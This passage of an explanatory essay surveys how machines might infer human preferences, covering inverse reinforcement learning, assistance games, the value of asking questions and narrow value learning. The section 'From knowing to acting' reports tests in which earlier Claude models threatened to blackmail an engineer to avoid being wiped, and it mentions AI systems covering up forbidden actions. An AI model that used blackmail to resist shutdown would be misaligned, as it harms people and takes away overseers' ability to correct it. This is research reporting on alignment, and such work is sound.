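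The data might therefore help identify preferences if researchers used it to learn what errors people make. Shah and colleagues tried learning people's errors from tasks with known goals, but only with simulated people. In many of the experiments in this data, real people pursued goals that the experimenter set. A model of errors learned from them would be far better supported by evidence than most of the biases researchers write into their models by hand, though it might not carry over from choices between slot machines to choices between job offers.

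### Predicting what people approve of

Language models are also good at predicting people's average moral judgements. In 2023, the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rate how ethical the behaviour was in 464 short scenarios. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Centaur also predicted choices in an experiment on moral decisions that was not in its training data.

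Predicting a particular person is harder. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave a language model detailed information about individual Americans and, in 19 studies, had it answer new questions as each of them would. It reproduced their answers with 75 per cent accuracy, but was no less accurate when given only basic facts such as age and sex. The correlation between the simulated and real answers was about 0.2. Accuracy can be high even when the correlation is low. If three people in four agree with a statement, a model that always predicts agreement will be right 75 per cent of the time, even though it cannot identify who disagrees.

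Even perfect predictions of people's moral judgements would only predict what they approve of, which can differ from what they want. In surveys from 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that most people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. They wanted other people to buy such cars, but would rather ride in one that protected its passengers. A machine that bought them a car based on their moral judgements would buy one they didn't want. Perhaps it should, since their approval matters too, but it would need to distinguish approval from preference.

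### What GPT-4's good answers showed

In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that OpenAI's GPT-4 should make people more hopeful about alignment. He was challenging the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had written about someone who wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and a genie that grants the wish in a way that hurts her. The wish leaves out most of what the person wants, including for her to be unharmed. A complete wish would have to contain every judgement the person would make about possible outcomes.

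As Barnett reads MIRI's earlier work, MIRI thought that specifying what people want was a serious difficulty in itself, separate from getting a machine to obey the specification. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". But GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. A programmer could ask it to judge outcomes and use its answers to score them, instead of writing the scoring rule by hand. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about what people want.

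Yudkowsky replied in the comments that it had never seemed hard for a superintelligent machine to predict what people would approve of, and that the hard part was getting the machine to prefer those things. On this view, the complexity of human wishes matters because programmers have to put something more complicated into the machine's preferences, and they don't know how to put anything there reliably. Another critic pointed out that a very short program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this would solve alignment. A defender of Barnett answered that a stranger would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

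Much of this argument is about who said what before 2023, and only part of it affects whether human preferences are identifiable. Whether a machine acts on what it has learned depends on how people build and train it, so a failure to do so would not be evidence about the human record. Barnett's claim about the scoring rule does concern the record, and GPT-4 is good evidence for a limited version of it. The model had learned from text what could go wrong in rescuing someone's mother, so nobody had to list all the possibilities.

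But Barnett's argument uses ordinary human judgement as its standard. That is enough for the burning building, where what people say and what they want hardly ever differ. When people misjudge what they want, a scoring rule that reproduces their judgements will be wrong in the same way. GPT-4's good answers also depended on more than the record. A model trained only to continue text can continue a blackmail letter as fluently as a sermon, but OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on people's ratings of its answers. Those ratings served the same purpose as the labels specifying whether a model should imitate Goofus or Gallant.

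According to one comment on Barnett's post, a machine that understands the world well needs only a short instruction to pick out any goal in it, so what matters is whether the right goal is simpler than its rivals. GPT-4 made "what people want" and "the opposite of what people want" equally easy to specify, so it gave the correct account no new advantage in simplicity over its opposite.

### From knowing to acting

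*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other half of the dispute. It describes tests that put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system learns that the engineer about to wipe it is having an affair. Some earlier models threatened to expose the engineer. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that this "could be considered blackmail" and then decided that the system's assigned goal was more important. The models could evidently predict how people would describe the act.

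Training a model on about 10,000 examples of Claude refusing similar temptations reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed Claude thinking through its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1 per cent. The researchers got the same result from a set of conversations only one twenty-eighth as long, in which the user has the ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19 per cent.

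These results partly support both sides. Knowing that an act was blackmail didn't stop the models from doing it, as Yudkowsky would expect. But a small amount of training on reasons changed their behaviour in quite different circumstances, probably more easily because they already understood those reasons.

Kutasov and colleagues think the model behaved badly partly because it took the dilemma for the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories usually do. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on new stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's values cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The model had learned from human writing both what blackmail is and how a character who commits it behaves, and the researchers had to choose which it would act on.

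Such success is not typical. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions AI systems attacking real people's computers and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations. For now, a machine that could describe human preferences perfectly might still not act on them.

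### People's talk about their own mistakes

The best argument that text can reveal what people want, and not just predict their judgements, starts from the fact that people write a lot about their mistakes. They say they meant to phone and forgot, should never have sent the email, or married too young. Chess players put question marks next to bad moves, and programmers label changes to their code as fixes. A language model can't predict this text well without learning which actions people regard as mistakes. So the training data may already contain the missing assumptions about human error.

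Researchers can check a prediction that a diner who eats cake will call it a lapse the next day. This partly answers Christiano's objection that nobody can train a model of mistakes by checking its predictions.

People's comments on their own choices could make it much easier to infer what they want. If a diner makes 99 choices and any of them might be a mistake, there are 2⁹⁹ possible combinations of mistaken and intended choices. Now suppose the diner comments on every choice, saying either "I wanted that" or "I shouldn't have done that". An observer who assumes the comments are all true is left with one combination, and an observer who assumes they are all false is left with its reverse. Either way, the observer only has to decide whether the diner means what they say, instead of judging each of the 99 choices separately.

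But the comments can't logically settle that question on their own, because they are behaviour too, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers everything the diner would ever say. No amount of text will change that. An observer has to assume that people are usually sincere and usually right about their own mistakes.

That is still far less than researchers seemed to need before. If people's own comments reveal most of their mistakes, researchers don't have to list every human bias and measure its size in every situation. They can also test the assumption in some areas. Chess programs now play much better than any human, so a researcher could use one to count how many of the moves that players regret were really bad. The researcher would have to assume that the players wanted to win, but that is safer than assuming a whole theory of how they think. The argument from people's talk is a fairly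 good answer to the claim that nobody could ever supply a usable model of human error.

People's comments on their past decisions are less useful where hindsight makes most of them wrong in the same direction, since more text then only makes the machine more confident of the error. People also can't write about mistakes that nobody has noticed. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, and many of their books discuss how much blood to take and when. A machine that had read only those books might conclude that the mistake was to take too little. But it is also clear from the books that the patients wanted to recover. A machine that combined this with better medical knowledge could work out that bleeding was a mistake before anyone had said so. The written record is most useful in cases like this, where people agree about the goal and the machine knows more than they do about how to reach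 it.

The diner regrets the cake in January and the promise in February, and knowing more facts wouldn't settle which regret to believe. People have written a great deal in support of both, and counting those texts would show only which regret people write about more. A model trained on all of it may predict exactly what the diner will say in either month, but its predictions would still fit two different accounts of what the diner wants.

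## Acting on a set of possible preferences

The main reply to the problem of non-uniqueness is that machines can often act well without identifying a person's exact preferences. They can keep a list of the preferences that fit the person's behaviour, look for an action that does well under all of them, and ask the person when there isn't one. A machine that books lunch for the diner, for example, could choose a restaurant that serves both cake and fruit without determining which regret to believe.

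*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a two-player game, now called an *assistance game*. A person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a set of possible reward functions and a probability for each, and revises the probabilities as it watches the person act. It gains nothing by pursuing a mistaken guess, because its reward depends on the person's true reward function.

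The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that saw this would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

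Much of the human record comes from people who were not trying to teach anyone what they wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a grid with two rewarding areas. A person acting only for themselves went straight to the better area and stayed there, so a robot watching them learned little about the other. A person who was teaching the robot visited both. A machine that deals with people directly can therefore get evidence that is missing from records of their ordinary lives.

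### What a question is worth

Suppose a machine is planning a surprise holiday and can book either a mountain trek or a weekend in a hotel. It assigns equal probability to the person loving and hating long walks. The trek is worth 10 to someone who loves them and −20 to someone who hates them, while the hotel is worth 4 or 5. Asking would spoil some of the surprise, reducing the value of the holiday by 1.

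If the machine doesn't ask, the trek has an expected value of (10 − 20)/2 = −5 and the hotel (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5. If it asks, it can book the trek for someone who loves walking and the hotel for someone who doesn't. The expected value is then (10 + 5)/2 − 1 = 6.5, so it should ask. Asking is best as long as the machine puts the chance that the person loves walking between about 17 and 96 per cent.

This assumes that the answer is always right. If people misjudge their own tastes one time in ten, asking is worth only 4.95. If they misjudge them more than about 13 per cent of the time, the machine should book the hotel without asking. So to know whether a question is worthwhile, the machine needs a behavioural model of how people answer.

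### When the answer changes nothing

Now suppose the trek is worth either 10 or −10, and staying at home is worth 0. The machine also considers two behavioural models equally likely, one in which people say what they want and one in which they always say the opposite. A person who says "yes" to the trek may want to go and be saying so, or may dread it and be saying the opposite. Either answer leaves the odds even, so the trek still has an expected value of 0, and the machine has lost 1 by asking.

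Asking further questions doesn't help, because a person who says the opposite of what they want would do the same when answering those. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of observation can rule out this mirrored account of behaviour, in which people act against their own preferences. Switching off the machine is also behaviour, so a machine that treated the mirrored account as a real possibility could interpret it as a request to carry on.

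A modest assumption about sincerity is enough to make the question useful. If the machine assigns a 95 per cent probability to people being sincere, a "yes" raises the expected value of the trek to 9. Half of all people say "yes", so asking is worth 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. In this example, asking is worthwhile whenever the probability of sincerity is above 60 per cent, but the machine can't learn that probability from the answers.

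Assistance games include assumptions of this kind. The game's definition includes the possible reward functions and their probabilities, and the person chooses well given their own reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method for finding the best strategies also assumes that the two players can agree on them in advance, which the researchers call "clearly infeasible in reality". The very broad priors that Russell recommended in his Edge essay can therefore be broad about what people want, but not about how those wants lead to behaviour.

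### When the assumptions are wrong

A machine that narrows the set of possible preferences by assumption may exclude the true one. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied the consequences using simulations in which a noisily rational person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions. The robot can obey, or it can infer what the person wants from all the orders so far and take the action that seems best.

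An obedient robot does as well as the person giving the orders, but a robot with a correct model eventually does better because it follows the good orders and ignores the mistaken ones. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually improve on obedience, though it also takes longer to learn.

Assuming the wrong amount of noise again does no harm to a robot that chooses the preference under which the orders are most probable. A fully Bayesian robot would do better if all its assumptions were correct, but it is more vulnerable to this mistake because the assumed noise determines how quickly the orders outweigh its prior.

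Leaving out something the person cares about is much worse than including something irrelevant. Suppose coffee comes in three sizes, and the robot assumes that people want either as much coffee as possible or as little as possible. Neither preference makes a medium cup the best choice, so the robot treats every order for a medium as a mistake and brings a small or a large. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still learned what the person wanted.

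Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. Some preference should nearly always explain a single order, so their robot obeyed the first ten orders while checking how many its model could explain one at a time. If too many had no explanation, it kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

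The check can't detect that a robot has a person's preferences backwards, because the mirrored account also explains every order. Obedience is also a safe fallback only if people's orders tend to be good for them. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. This is sensible for people as we know them, but it relies on knowing something about people besides their orders.

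### Predictions that hold for every candidate

Economists have looked for questions that have the same answer under every reward function that fits the data. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a test for whether a prediction about behaviour is the same under all of these reward functions. It is the same when a policy only removes an option, or only changes rewards by an amount fixed in advance, such as the toll on the road to the cottage. The prediction generally depends on which reward function is used when the policy changes where actions lead, changes rewards by a percentage, or gives one group the preferences of another.

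The effect of a percentage subsidy is hard to predict when the data don't determine the cost it applies to. Suppose firms' behaviour is consistent with an entry cost of £1 million, but also with an entry cost of £3 million and a larger payment when the firm closes and sells its equipment. A grant of £200,000 has the same effect in both cases, but a grant of 20 per cent of the entry cost is worth £200,000 in the first and £600,000 in the second. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated a similar subsidy and found that a wrong assumption about firms' costs could make the predicted effect too large or even put it in the wrong direction.

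Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested this with data on American farmland. An earlier model of whether landowners plant crops had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. They added resale prices, which they treated as a measure of what a field's future is worth to its owner, the quantity *V* that was missing in the example of the flat and the cottage. The prices were inconsistent with the earlier assumption. Yet both models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in the returns from crops, because that prediction doesn't depend on the missing numbers. The models predicted different, and in some cases opposite, responses to an increase in replanting costs, similar to a tax on fertiliser.

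Predicting what people would do is also easier than predicting whether they would be better off. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that data can be enough to determine how people would respond to a policy but not how much they would gain or lose from it. For a machine that is supposed to help people, the gain or loss is usually more important.

Some comparisons of welfare are still possible in the old environment, because every reward that fits a noisily rational person's behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies there. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) uses this to estimate, for example, how much worse off people would be if a website removed an option, with a margin of error.

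When the answer does vary between candidates, researchers can calculate its range, as Kalouptsidi and other colleagues did in later work. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) instead proposes choosing which numbers to assume based on the question a researcher wants to answer, so that small errors in those numbers affect the answer as little as possible. A machine could similarly act without asking when every candidate gives nearly the same answer, and ask otherwise.

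### Average, worst case and regret

If the candidates disagree about what to do, the machine needs a rule for choosing. The table applies three rules to the surprise holiday.

| Choice | Person loves walking | Person hates walking | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trek | 10 | −20 | −5 | −20 | 25 |
| Hotel | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Ask first | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 | 1 |

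The *expected-value rule* picks the option with the highest average value, so the machine asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot in an assistance game should follow this rule once it can learn nothing more, by acting on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. This policy is best only if the probabilities the robot assigns to those functions are right.

The *worst-case rule* ignores the probabilities and picks the choice with the best guaranteed result. Here, booking the hotel and asking the question both guarantee 4. If asking lowered the result by slightly more than 1, a machine using this rule would book the hotel without asking, and people who love walking would never get their trek.

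The *least-regret rule* picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest possible regret is 6 for the hotel and 1 for asking, so the machine asks. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend this rule when there are no probabilities. They also use the smallest regret a machine can guarantee to measure how uninformative its data are for a particular task. If the machine had to choose between the trek and the hotel without asking, this measure would be 6. If a regret of 6 is too much to risk, neither choice is safe enough, and the machine needs more information or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

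All three rules can fail if the candidates' values have no limits. In the example of the flat and the cottage, the overnight lift was worth half of *v*(B), which could be any number. If the lift might be worth 2,000 or −2,000, the machine risks a regret of 2,000 whether it offers the lift or not, and the behaviour doesn't rule out larger figures. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that without limits, the largest regret is infinite for every policy. Researchers avoid this by restricting rewards to a range such as −1 to 1, but it isn't clear what bias a particular range introduces.

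Averaging has a similar problem. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal probability to every reward function in that range makes some policies more likely than others before the machine has observed anything. They propose priors that favour no policy in advance. This is reasonable if the machine knows nothing about the person, but we already know that people are more likely to do some things than others, such as sleep at night rather than stay up until morning.

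The average also depends on the unit of measurement. Dividing all the values for the person who hates walking by ten would not change any of that person's choices, even between gambles with known odds. But the trek would be worth 10 or −2, an average of 4, and the hotel 4 or 0.5, an average of 2.25, so the machine would book the trek instead of the hotel. It can put both candidates on the same scale by assuming that the person's choices would be equally noisy in either case, but then its decision depends on another assumption about how people err.

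### A narrower aim

A machine has less to infer about a person's preferences if its aim is narrower. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, a 2015 essay by Christiano on Arbital, distinguishes two aims. Under the ambitious aim, a machine learns what someone wants in the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing it after they die. Under the narrow aim, it learns what they are trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct what the person would recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't replace their short-term goals with ones it predicts would serve them better.

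The narrow aim avoids many of the hardest cases. The machine doesn't have to decide how to weigh someone's own welfare against other people's, or predict what that person would want from a technology nobody has invented. It can also leave much of the reward function unidentified. For example, a machine can book dental appointments without identifying whether its owner enjoys drilling or wants healthy teeth, because both lead to the same appointment. But a machine that has learned only to arrange drilling will keep doing so even if someone invents a pill that makes drilling unnecessary.

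The machine still needs a behavioural model, if only to tell whether "Tuesday" was a mistake for "Thursday". But the owner can confirm the day, and the machine can make the ordinary assumption that people are sincere about their appointments. That assumption is much safer here than for someone's account of what makes their life worth living.

Most assistance games that researchers have solved are narrow in this sense. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve them that also allowed for people who are not fully rational, but the games were still small, with about ten possible reward functions and goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised the number of possible reward functions to about 10⁴⁰⁰. This makes the machine less likely to have left out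 the true one, which was the most harmful error in Milli and colleagues' simulations. But the assistant still learns to respond to a given model of how people behave, and adding more possible goals does not test that model.

Christiano doubts that the narrow aim is enough in the long run. A sufficiently capable machine could make far better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use those plans. Many of the improvements would go beyond correcting simple errors, so people would find them harder to recognise. But Arbital's essay gives some reasons to think that narrow learning could go further than it seems. Whatever else people want, they usually want to stay in control of their machines, gain resources and understand the world better. A machine could use its full abilities to help with these goals and leave the final ones to its owner.

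However, goals of this kind are useful only as means to other goals. Someone saving dollars would stop if dollars no longer bought anything, and a machine would need some information about what the money was for to stop at the right point too.

Christiano also suggests that machines could help people think about what they want, by giving them time and advisers and correcting errors in their reasoning. The machines would need to know only how someone wants to deliberate, not what they will conclude. But people can have bad preferences about deliberation too. Someone who has not yet read any opposing arguments might ask a machine to make them permanently certain of their political views, and years later be glad that it couldn't.

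The narrow aim also offers little guidance when someone gives the machine conflicting tasks. For example, the diner might ask it in January to stop them from ordering cake, then tell it in February to order a slice.
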